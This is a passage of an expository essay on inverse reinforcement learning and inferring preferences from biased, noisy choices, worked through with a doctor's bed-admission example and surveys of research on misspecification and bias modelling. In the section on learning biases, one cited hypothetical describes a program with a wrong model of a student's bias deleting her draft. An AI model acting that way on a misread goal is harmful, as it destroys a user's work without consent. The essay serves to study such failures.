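In practice, builders assume a planner from the start, usually the one with choice probabilities proportional to exp(βR), known as the noisy-choice model or Boltzmann rationality. When there are two options, A and B, the odds of choosing A are exp(β(R_A − R_B)) to 1. Suppose the doctor gives one kind of patient a monitored bed 80 per cent of the time and a seat in the waiting room 20 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so

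β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Her choices determine only the product of β and how much more she values the bed than the seat. If β is 0.139, she values the bed 10 units more but often fails to act on that preference, and she would regret one decision in five. If β is 13.9, her choices follow even slight preferences closely, but she values the bed only a tenth of a unit more, so she would hardly mind which option the patient got.

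If β is the same for all her decisions, this ambiguity does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under this model a wrong β only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change how the reward function ranks policies. So if the first doctor's preference for a bed is 10 times larger than the builder thinks, all her other preferences are too.

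A problem arises when β varies from one situation to another. Suppose the doctor considers a bed equally valuable for patients with chest pain and patients who have fallen, but sees most of the falls late in night shifts, when her choices are noisier. She gives a bed to 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. For the falls, the product is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A builder who assumes the same β for both groups will conclude that a bed matters 3.4 times as much for chest pain. When only one bed is left, the copy will always give it to the patient with chest pain, although the doctor thinks the two claims are equal. If her choices were equally noisy for both groups, the same percentages would mean that she does value a bed less for falls, and the copy would be right.

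The model also assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Skalse and Abate showed that the model identifies the best policies correctly only if the person's most likely choices are always those that her own reward function ranks highest. The doctor meets this condition with the chest-pain patients but not with the breathless ones, because she usually gives them a monitored bed they don't need. The model would so infer that she wants them to have one. For single decisions like these, if the reward function is unrestricted, inverse reinforcement learning with this model gives the same answer as taking a clone's most likely choice.

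### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No planner that a builder writes down will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the reward function. Skalse and Abate found that the older assumption, that people always choose optimally, tolerates no error. The noisy-choice model tolerates more, but researchers disagree about how reassuring this is.

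Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when the options form a continuum, like doses of a drug. For any recorded choices and any assumed planner, there could be a person who differs from that planner by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward function the program gets badly wrong. They construct this person by altering her behaviour at exactly the recorded choices. They think real people are unlikely to err in this way.

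Their encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D.

The reward parameters are the unknown numbers in the reward function, such as the value of a bed. D is the average divergence between what the person does and what the assumed planner would do with her true reward function. If she chooses a bed 60 per cent of the time and the planner would choose it 50 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. The constant c is the minimum curvature that the bound requires of the logarithm of a choice's probability as the parameters change. If c is 1, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a builder who improves the planner can expect to infer a more accurate reward function.

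Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They trained a clone on the pooled games of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position from the clone's behaviour. Its error fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards the clone's actual play. But the pad's position was the only unknown, and the researchers knew the right answer, whereas the doctor's reward function has many unknown parts whose true values nobody can look up.

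Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error. If R is a reward function, 0.01R and −0.01R are close together as lists of numbers, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. By this measure, a small change in behaviour can mean a large change in the reward function inferred under the noisy-choice model. A few hundred records, for instance, can't show whether the doctor chooses a bed 51 per cent of the time or 49, but under the model the first figure implies that she prefers the bed and the second that she prefers the waiting room. Her choices alone don't show whether she has no strong preference, in which case inferring the wrong one hardly matters, or a strong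 preference and a lot of noise, in which case it matters a great deal.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a very small error about how a person discounts the future can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to hers. Suppose the doctor values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 of the same reward today. Her reward function might contain a penalty of 90 today that always brings a bonus of 100 tomorrow. These cancel out for her, so nobody can tell from her choices whether they are there. A builder who assumes 0.91 instead will value the pair at 1. If the penalty is 9,000 and the bonus 10,000, they still cancel out for her, but the builder now values them at 100, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. The same kind of problem arises if the builder is slightly wrong about how her actions affect what happens next.

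Hong and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about discounting. In their analysis, the divergence in behaviour grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate, so a small error has little effect. The two results differ largely because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate point out that this assumption is false in most real cases, and the hidden cost and bonus show why.

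Skalse and Abate study what can be guaranteed across a very wide range of reward functions, so their results don't show that typical errors are large. They suggest that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included. A builder could allow only a few weights, for risk, pain, waiting time and age. This would exclude strange combinations of penalties and bonuses, but also anything else the doctor cares about. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses both the many reward functions that fit the same choices and the errors in the planner. It likewise holds that no realistic model of behaviour will be free of error.

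### What else the builder can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. They use the term for assumptions about people's aims or errors that observation alone can't supply. Two modest ones would exclude the absurd doctors. The builder could assume that the doctor gets what she wants more often than she would by chance, which excludes the doctor who tries to harm people and fails. The builder could also assume that her reward function is about what happens to patients, not about which actions she takes, which excludes the doctor who wants to do exactly what she does.

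This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem as a reason for general scepticism, but it doesn't settle what the builder should do about the elderly patients. Both assumptions hold whether the doctor values their admission less, misjudges their risk or follows an old habit. The builder could rule out the first explanation by also assuming that she values all patients equally, but if that were false, the builder's values would replace hers.

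*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for such assumptions. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and a program learns from them what "bias" and "preference" mean. It can then use psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias as evidence about what people want, instead of treating them as more behaviour to predict. A builder who starts from a language model has many of these texts to draw on. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too closely entangled for a few examples to separate them. For example, Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very similar to a taste. The program would then handle the labelled examples well but make large errors elsewhere.

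Another reply is that people recognise each other's mistakes every day. A colleague who sees the doctor order a scan for the wrong one of two patients called Smith knows at once that she didn't mean to. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer someone's goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. Their program is designed to do the same by modelling people as planners who look only a limited number of steps ahead, act, and then plan again.

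Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. This helps a builder because the doctor's colleagues can apply those assumptions without anyone writing them down. They will probably agree about the two Smiths, but are less likely to agree about the elderly patients. If they do agree about those patients, it may be because they all misjudge the risk in the same way.

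The doctor can also explain why she sends older patients home. In the theorem, a person's policy includes what she would say, so many planners could produce her explanation too. She might be defending a habit, or giving the answer she thinks the hospital wants. But assuming that she is usually sincere and knows something about her own reasons is much weaker than assuming that she usually chooses well. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to approve of more patience than they show, and such a difference may reveal a bias. Deciding whether their actions or their approval is closer to what they want still requires an assumption.

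Evidence about how the doctor reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a strong hand. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps that lead to it are different. One could read those steps in a computer program, provided the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. Nobody can read the doctor's brain this way, but eye-tracking might show that she skips the blood results of older patients, which would point to misjudgement rather than a difference in values.

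The builder can also change what she knows, for example by having the hospital show her a reliable estimate of each patient's risk before she decides. Her threshold for older patients should fall from 15 to 10 per cent if she has been misjudging their risk and believes the estimate, but stay at 15 if she values their admission less. The theorem still applies, because she might be following the estimate only to please the hospital, but that possibility is much easier to investigate than an unlimited range of planners.

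The theorem limits only what the builder can learn about the doctor's aims. The builder can still improve predictions that the hospital can check. Averaging out the noise in the doctor's judgements makes these predictions more accurate, whatever her aims are. If she writes down her estimates, comparing them with outcomes can also show whether she underestimates the risk for older patients.

The builder doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity, either. On an ordinary shift, the explanations of how she treats the elderly lead to different decisions only for people over 80 whose risk is between 10 and 15 per cent. If they make up 2 per cent of the 3,600 patients she sees in a year, the copy can refer all 72 of them to her.

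## Correcting for bias with a model of how the person errs

If the doctor could err in any way at all, her decisions fit every reward function. A builder who lists a few plausible errors can use the doctor's decisions to choose between them.

Most research doesn't go that far. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economics and machine learning infer preferences from behaviour, and describes both fields as assuming that people choose rationally. Both often use the noisy-choice model, but they interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, and seem erratic only because they notice things the observer can't. On this interpretation, if the doctor gives a bed to the grey-faced patient rather than to another with the same records, she hasn't made a mistake, and a copy of her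 judgement shouldn't correct the choice.

Assuming that people are rational can work well when their errors are small. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and used them to recommend routes, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano also gave driving from one place to another as an example of a task where a simple account of people's errors is good enough. The builder needs a more detailed account for the doctor's admissions.

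### From a list of biases to a corrected copy

The builder writes each suspected bias as a planner, so that it predicts what she would do for any given reward function. For every combination of a planner p and a reward function R, a program then works out how probable her decisions would be, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(p, R | decisions) ∝ P(decisions | p, R) × P(p, R).

The last term is how plausible the combination of bias and reward function was before anyone looked at her decisions. Once the program has inferred both, the copy uses the reward function with an unbiased planner.

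Suppose the doctor sends home 80 per cent of patients who have a small risk of a serious complication in about a week. She may really prefer this, because she thinks being at home is worth the risk to them. Or she may neglect delayed harm, hardly thinking about next week at three in the morning even though she would hate the complication to happen. Both explanations fit her records equally well, so the builder writes test cases in which the same complication is just as likely and just as bad but would come within hours. If she has a real preference, she should still send such a patient home with a probability of 0.8. If she neglects delayed harm, the probability should fall to 0.3, because this harm isn't delayed.

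The two explanations start out equally likely, and she sends home the patients in three different test cases. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 under a real preference and 0.3³ = 0.027 under neglect. The probability of a real preference is now

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) = 0.95.

If she kept the patient in a fourth case, it would fall to 84 per cent.

Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that sending a patient home means a loss of 20 units if she was only neglecting the harm, and that keeping the patient means a loss of 2 units if she had a real preference. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 for sending the patient home and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 for keeping the patient, so the copy should send the patient home. After only two test cases, when the probability of a real preference was 88 per cent, the copy should still have kept the patient.

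The calculation is valid only if the list of explanations includes the true one. Perhaps a nurse at the doctor's previous hospital visited every discharged patient the same evening, and the doctor still sends people home out of habit. This explanation might predict her answer in each test case with a probability of 0.9. If the builder had included it and started with all three explanations equally likely, her three answers would have led to probabilities of 57 per cent for habit, 40 per cent for a real preference and 2 per cent for neglect. The earlier figure of 95 per cent for a real preference assumed that neglect was the only alternative.

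More test cases would make the builder surer of the wrong answer, but they could also show that something is missing. If she sends home the patients in all 20 cases, the odds favour a real preference over neglect by more than 300 million to 1. Yet someone who sends home 80 per cent of such patients would send home all 20 only about once in 90 times. So the builder should compare the explanations with each other and also check whether the best one predicts her answers as well as it should.

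### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this procedure to people who have false beliefs or abandon their plans. Its simulated agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut shop.

The agents follow the noisy-choice model, but some of them discount rewards hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures how impatient the agent is. Suppose the café is worth 8, a donut is worth 5 and k is 1. At the start, a donut shop is three steps away and counts for 5/4 = 1.25. The café is five steps away and counts for 8/6 = 1.33, so the agent sets off for the café. But its route passes the donut shop. At the door, the donut counts for its full 5 and the café, two steps further on,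 counts for 8/3 = 2.67, so the agent goes in and has a donut.

Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this change of mind, and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to the café to avoid walking past the donuts. Agents can also be wrong about which places are open.

The program infers from an agent's path what the agent likes, what it believes, how impatient it is, how noisy its choices are, and whether it is naive or sophisticated. The program tries every combination of values on a grid, treating them all as equally likely at first. If an agent heads for the café but ends up with a donut, the program finds that the agent is either naive or very noisy in its choices. If it is naive, it must like the café more than the donuts, or it wouldn't have gone that way, but not so much more that it could resist them. If an agent takes the long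 route to the café, the program finds another possibility, that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed.

In another example, an agent eats donuts on two days and takes the long route to the café on another. A model that leaves out inconsistency over time implies that the agent prefers donuts, and can explain the café visit only as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59 per cent probability that the agent prefers the café.

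Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew what was open, and saw two earlier trips that suggested it liked the café best. They thought it most plausible that the agent had given in to temptation on the short route and avoided temptation on the long one. Another 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three most likely explanations for each path were the same as theirs. Of a further 50 people who saw the agent that had donuts twice, 54 per cent thought it preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

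This agreement suggests that the list contains explanations people find natural. It can't show that the explanations are true, because the agents were not real people whose preferences someone could check. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than other people's guesses is a priority.

The distinction between naive and sophisticated agents could matter for the doctor. Suppose she asks a colleague to decide which patients go home towards the end of a night shift. If she is sophisticated, she does this because she knows she discharges people too readily when she is tired, which is good evidence that she cares about the delayed harm. A model that assumes rational choice might instead infer that she dislikes making these decisions.

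### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, provide a longer list of biased planners. They start from the Bellman equation, which describes a rational one:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the planner takes every possible next situation s′ and adds the reward r for getting there to the value of s′ discounted by γ. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the probability P of reaching s′, and chooses the action with the highest average.

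Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives the noisy-choice model. Distorting the probabilities makes the agent too optimistic, too pessimistic, or too confident that it can control chance events. Distorting the rewards can make losses count for more than gains. Lowering γ or limiting how many steps ahead the agent looks makes it short-sighted.

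Chan and colleagues simulated such agents in small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the program the exact bias of each agent. For every type of bias except the one that distorts gains and losses, there was some strength at which the program, given enough data, inferred the reward function better from the biased agent than from a rational one.

They found the same in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. There were four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the program typically still gave it about 25 per cent, because the driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward function was. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50 per cent. A driver planning three steps ahead who cared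 a great deal about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged.

The doctor's bias could be informative in the same way. Suppose a bed is worth 10, and the builder doesn't know whether she values treating a certain kind of patient in time at 50 or 100. If the patient's risk is 30 per cent and she judges it correctly, treatment is worth 15 or 30 to her, so she admits the patient either way and the builder learns nothing. If she sees only half of every risk, and the builder knows this, treatment seems worth 7.5 or 15 to her. She then admits the patient only if the value is 100, so the builder can tell which value she holds. A builder who can choose the cases could learn as much from an unbiased doctor by using a patient whose risk is 15 per cent, so the bias helps most when the builder has to work with whatever patients came in.

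Modelling a person's bias wrongly harms the inferences much more than modelling it correctly improves them. When Chan and colleagues' program treated systematically biased agents as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its starting guesses, so it would have done better to ignore the agents' behaviour. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases the program did much better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it used the noisy-choice model. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness.

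This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error about discounting can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. But their proof relies on large hidden penalties and bonuses that cancel out, and the reward functions in the random decision problems, which consist of three numbers, can hardly contain those. If a builder allows only a few weights in the doctor's reward function, a roughly correct model of her bias is probably enough. However, Chan and colleagues tested only simulated agents, and they say that benefiting from a bias still requires a precise model of it.

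### Learning the bias from data

The builder may not know which biases to list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that assumes she is impatient might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

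They tried to learn the planner instead. Their program uses a neural network that takes in a task and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Because of the impossibility theorem, this can't work without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Each of the two versions of their method adds another assumption. In the first, the program is given the person's reward functions for some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the reward functions for the rest. In the second, the program is given no reward functions, but they assumed that the person is close to optimal. The program trains the network to plan well, then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

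Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated agents in mazes. Six agents acted without noise. One was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naive about temptation, or sophisticated about it. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. To score an inferred reward function, they found the optimal plan for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also measured how many of an agent's actions the program predicted in new mazes.

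| What the program assumed | Reward earned, all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Agent is noisy but otherwise optimal | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Some reward functions known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Agent is close to optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Neither of the last two | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Agent is optimal (exact planner, no network) | 72% | 98% | 26% |

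Learning the bias earned 7 to 10 percentage points more than the better of the two fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues thought that the loss from using a network outweighed this gain, because an exact planner reached 98 per cent with the optimal agent. That agent had neither bias nor noise. The exact planner also did well with the biased agents that weren't noisy, but it earned only 9 per cent with the noisy version of the optimal agent. The doctor's decisions are noisy too, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the exact planner for her.

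The program that made neither of the extra assumptions predicted the optimal agent's actions best, but the reward functions it inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner inferred the best reward functions, even though it predicted the agent's actions worst. Many situations had several equally good actions, which lowers all the prediction scores. These results support Christiano's warning that you can't tell from predictive accuracy whether a model of someone's mistakes is right.

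Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations for each agent, far more than the doctor could provide in tests. She might still do some tasks in which the builder knows her aim, such as only estimating patients' risks, with a reward for accuracy. The builder could measure how she misjudges risk in these tasks and assume that she misjudges it in the same way when she admits patients. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. For example, a doctor may estimate risks carefully at a desk but overlook much of the evidence on a busy ward.

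*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own measure of how reliably a person takes it into account, instead of using a single β for everything. After some initial demonstrations, the method draws the person's attention to features those demonstrations left unclear and asks for more. It models the two sets of demonstrations separately because the person was attending to different things in each. A builder could likewise ask the doctor to look closely at older patients' blood results and then decide some cases again. If she now admits more of these patients, she had probably been overlooking the results, although pointing them out may also lead her to give them too much weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the set of feasible reward functions rather than a single one. The copy could then refer a patient to the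 doctor when those functions favour different decisions.

### Deciding which choices count

Economists face the same problem when they want to know which policy would make people better off by their own standards. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid modelling people's errors. In their framework, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. If she sometimes picks each when both are available, the framework doesn't rank them. It never overrules a choice she makes consistently. In the later *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim says an advantage of this approach is that it requires no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, so the objection to an inner rational agent doesn't apply.

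One refinement of the framework is to discard choices that the builder has independent reason to suspect. Suppose that for some patients the doctor always chooses a monitored bed when she is rested, but sometimes chooses the waiting room when she is tired. Her choices as a whole don't establish a ranking of the two options. If the builder discards the choices she made when tired, the remaining choices place the bed first.

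But "never" is too strict for a noisy person. The doctor sometimes sends patients with chest pain to the waiting room even when she is rested, so the builder has to average out her noise first or replace "never" with "rarely". More seriously, the method can't detect an error she makes every time. If she always gave breathless patients a bed they didn't need, the framework would treat this as what she wants unless something other than her choices gave the builder a reason to discard those decisions.

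Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with suitable additional assumptions, people's choices can reveal both their preferences and the ways they fail to act on them. Their 2008 chapter, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describes people as departing from rationality when they do something they wouldn't do if they could fully assess its consequences. A false belief about risk would lead to such mistakes, and a builder could measure that belief with bets. The builder would offer the doctor a choice between two bets with the same small prize. One pays if a certain patient from an old, anonymous case got worse, and the other pays with a known chance of 10 per cent. If she prefers the known chance, she presumably thinks the patient's risk was below 10 per cent.

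This could settle why she admits older patients only when their risk is above 15 per cent, while her threshold for younger patients is 10 per cent. Suppose her bets imply an average risk of 8 per cent for a large group of older patients, of whom 12 per cent got worse. She then sees only two thirds of the risk, so a risk of 15 per cent looks like 10 per cent to her. Misjudgement explains the whole difference between her thresholds, and the copy should admit older patients at 10 per cent too. If her bets had implied 9.6 per cent instead, she would see four fifths of the risk, and 15 per cent would look like 12 per cent to her. Treating an older patient in time would then be worth 10/0.12, or about 83, compared with 100 for a younger one. The copy should correct the misjudgement but keep this difference in values, so it should admit older patients at 12 per cent.

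The method works only if the doctor cares about the prize and not how she wins it. Many doctors would dislike winning money because a patient got worse, and such a doctor would seem to underestimate every risk. The builder can check for this by also offering bets that the patient stayed well. If the doctor cares only about the prize, the probabilities implied by the two kinds of bet should add up to about 100 per cent.

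Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), rely on people who choose the same option however the options are presented. Suppose that 90 per cent of workers join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically, but 50 per cent join when they have to sign up. If automatic enrolment never puts anyone off, 50 per cent would join either way, 10 per cent would stay out either way, and 40 per cent would go along with the default. Among the 60 per cent who choose consistently, five in six want to join. Applying this figure to the other 40 per cent requires assuming either that the two groups have similar preferences or that the researcher can adjust for the differences.

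Their method concerns a population, but the transplant surgeon could provide similar data by judging many pairs of patients twice, once with age listed first on the form and once with waiting time first. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, she favours the younger patient both times in 40, favours the one who has waited longer both times in 30, and changes her answer in the other 30. The builder can then train the copy on the 70 consistent pairs. But the pairs on which she changes her answer are probably the close calls, so the copy will apply a rule learned from easier cases to the hardest ones. Some of her changes will also be random. Like Bernheim and Rangel's framework, the method can't detect errors that don't depend on how the form is arranged, such as the doctor's alarm about breathlessness.

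### How long she takes to decide

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how to use decision times to find out which option someone prefers when their choices are noisy. The option they choose more often isn't necessarily the one they prefer on average. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, the doctor favours the waiting room by 1 unit on six occasions out of ten and a bed by 10 units on the other four. She chooses the waiting room more often, but on average she values the bed 3.4 units more.

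The noisy-choice model excludes such cases because it assumes that noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't need this assumption. If the doctor chooses a bed with probability p, they prove that she values it at least as highly as the waiting room on average if

F_waiting(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_bed(t) for every time t.

Here F_bed(t) is the share of her bed decisions that she makes within time t, and F_waiting(t) is the same share for her waiting-room decisions. In other words, for every time limit t, she must have chosen the bed at least as often as the waiting room within that time.

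For example, suppose she judges 100 cases of this kind, choosing the bed 60 times and the waiting room 40 times. If she chooses the bed within ten seconds 25 times and the waiting room only 10 times, and the bed also leads at every other time limit, she values the bed at least as highly on average. If she instead makes 20 quick decisions for the waiting room and only 10 for the bed, the test is inconclusive. Her quick decisions suggest that she sometimes has strong reasons to prefer the waiting room, and these may outweigh the weaker preference she has for the bed on most occasions.

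If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal a doctor's preferences between options she has never compared. Suppose three patients need the last bed, and she gives it to Carla over Ahmed after some hesitation, but to Carla over Ben at once. Carla's claim seems only slightly stronger than Ahmed's but much stronger than Ben's, so the doctor would presumably choose Ahmed over Ben. Because her choices vary, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove, the right measure is the time within which she makes a share (1 − p)/p of her choices for Carla, where p is the probability that she chooses Carla, rather than her average time. If she chooses Carla over Ahmed 80 per cent of the time, this is the time within which she makes the fastest quarter of those choices.

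The test always finds the right preference in data generated by the standard models of noisy choice, and by a common psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option. But all these models treat errors as noise around the person's real preference. An error that the doctor makes every time is part of her average valuation, so the test will count it as a preference.

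Her alarm about breathlessness could make the test give the wrong answer. If she sends breathless patients to a monitored bed at once, and chooses the waiting room only when she stops to think, the test will identify the bed as her preference and class her more careful decisions as mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the link between slowness and error. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that mistakes correlate with response times in an online lottery experiment, but choosing between lotteries is unlikely to cause the alarm that a patient struggling for breath does.

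The test also needs many decisions about nearly identical cases, which the builder would have to collect in a test session rather than on the ward. The recorded times have to exclude reading and interruptions. The builder can still easily use slow decisions to find cases that the doctor should look at again.

### What each method needs

| Method | Extra data | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
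| List of biased planners | Test cases about which the listed explanations disagree | Her actual bias is on the list | Even the best explanation predicts her answers poorly |
| Learned planner | Many similar tasks, some with a known aim unless she is close to optimal | She errs in the same way in all of them | The bias differs from one set of tasks to another |
| Discarding suspect choices | Records of the conditions in which she made each choice | The remaining choices are sound | Her remaining predictions are no closer to outcomes |
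| Bets on outcomes | Her bets and the true frequencies | She cares only about the prize | Bets on getting worse and on staying well don't add up to 100 per cent |
| Change of framing | The same cases presented in two ways | Choices that survive the change show what she wants | She often switches away from the option that the framing favours |
| Response times | The time she takes over many near-identical cases | Stronger preferences make for faster choices, and her errors average out to zero | She reverses her quick choices when she has more time |

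## Asking the person which decisions were mistakes

The doctor's alarm about breathless patients affects her decision every time she sees one, so most methods that learn from her choices treat its effect as something she wants. She could correct this by saying that she sends too many of these patients to a monitored bed. She might be wrong about herself, but her statement is evidence that her records lack, because a decision doesn't show whether she would stand by it.

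### The surgeon at three in the morning

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg developed a method for collecting such evidence, with the transplant surgeon in mind. The surgeon who got the call at three in the morning was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. They want a program that predicts what the surgeon would say without ignorance, confusion or bias. Most people already criticise others' moral judgements for these faults, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think a program that removes the faults applies people's own standards.

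The researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They reword vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. Then they show the list to new people, who can object to it. In early surveys almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success, and the vast majority rejected race, religion and wealth. People disagreed about criminal records and about how many children or elderly relatives depend on the patient.

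People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should get, so the next step is to have them choose between two people. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give the example of a 34-year-old with two dependants who has three alcoholic drinks a day and a 46-year-old with one dependant who doesn't drink. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows the differences they consider too small to matter. After hundreds of these choices, a program can fit a model of how one surgeon weighs the features, and the researchers can test it on new pairs. Since the model uses features that people named, the surgeon can read it and compare it with what they believe about themselves.

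If people say that race shouldn't count but the model shows that it affects their decisions, Skorburg and colleagues would change the model to ignore race. They have in mind a consensus among many people. Someone building a copy of one doctor would go by what she says.

The surgeon would still make the decision at three in the morning. If the program's answer matched the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon could be more confident in it. If not, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or, if there was time, to ask the hospital's ethics committee.

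### Taking a postcode out of the doctor's model

Removing a feature that someone disowns is harder than it sounds. Suppose the builder fits a formula to the doctor's scores and finds that she gives patients from a poorer district 6 points fewer than others with the same symptoms. She is dismayed and says that postcode should not count. The builder sets the postcode weight to zero and refits the other weights to her old scores.

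One of the other features is whether the patient arrived without a referral letter, which has never mattered to her. Half of the patients come from the poorer district, and 80 per cent of them have no letter, compared with 20 per cent of the other half. This means that 80 per cent of the patients without a letter come from the poorer district, but only 20 per cent of those with one. For the same symptoms, her old scores are therefore lower for patients without a letter by an average of

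6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 points,

and the refitted formula takes off 3.6 points for a missing letter. Patients from the poorer district are more likely to lack one, so they still score 0.6 × 3.6, or about 2.2 points, lower on average. More than a third of the gap has survived. The formula also now takes 3.6 points off anyone from the better-off district who comes without a letter, which the doctor never did.

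Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect this kind of problem. They point out that postcodes can stand in for race and wealth even when a program has no information about either. They suggest measuring the remaining bias by comparing, for example, how often black and white patients get a kidney when their other features are equal. The builder should hold equal only the features that the doctor accepts as reasons. The refitted formula gives the same score to any two patients with the same symptoms and paperwork, so a comparison that holds the letter equal will find no gap. The builder needs the postcodes to make the comparison, so the hospital shouldn't delete them.

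A better repair is to include the postcode while fitting the formula and then give every patient the same value for it. The letter's weight stays at zero and the whole 6-point gap disappears. Fitting with the postcode included matters even more for a neural network with dozens of inputs, which might otherwise reconstruct the postcode almost exactly from the other inputs. But this repair can't correct for anything nobody recorded. If the doctor really reacts to worn clothes, and patients in worn clothes often have no letter, the formula may still penalise a missing letter.

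To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving people different amounts of information about the same case. If someone's judgement changes and she considers the new information relevant, they take the later judgement to be closer to her real values. The idea comes from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. A program could learn from such experiments how information changes a person's judgements and predict what she would say about a new case if she knew more.

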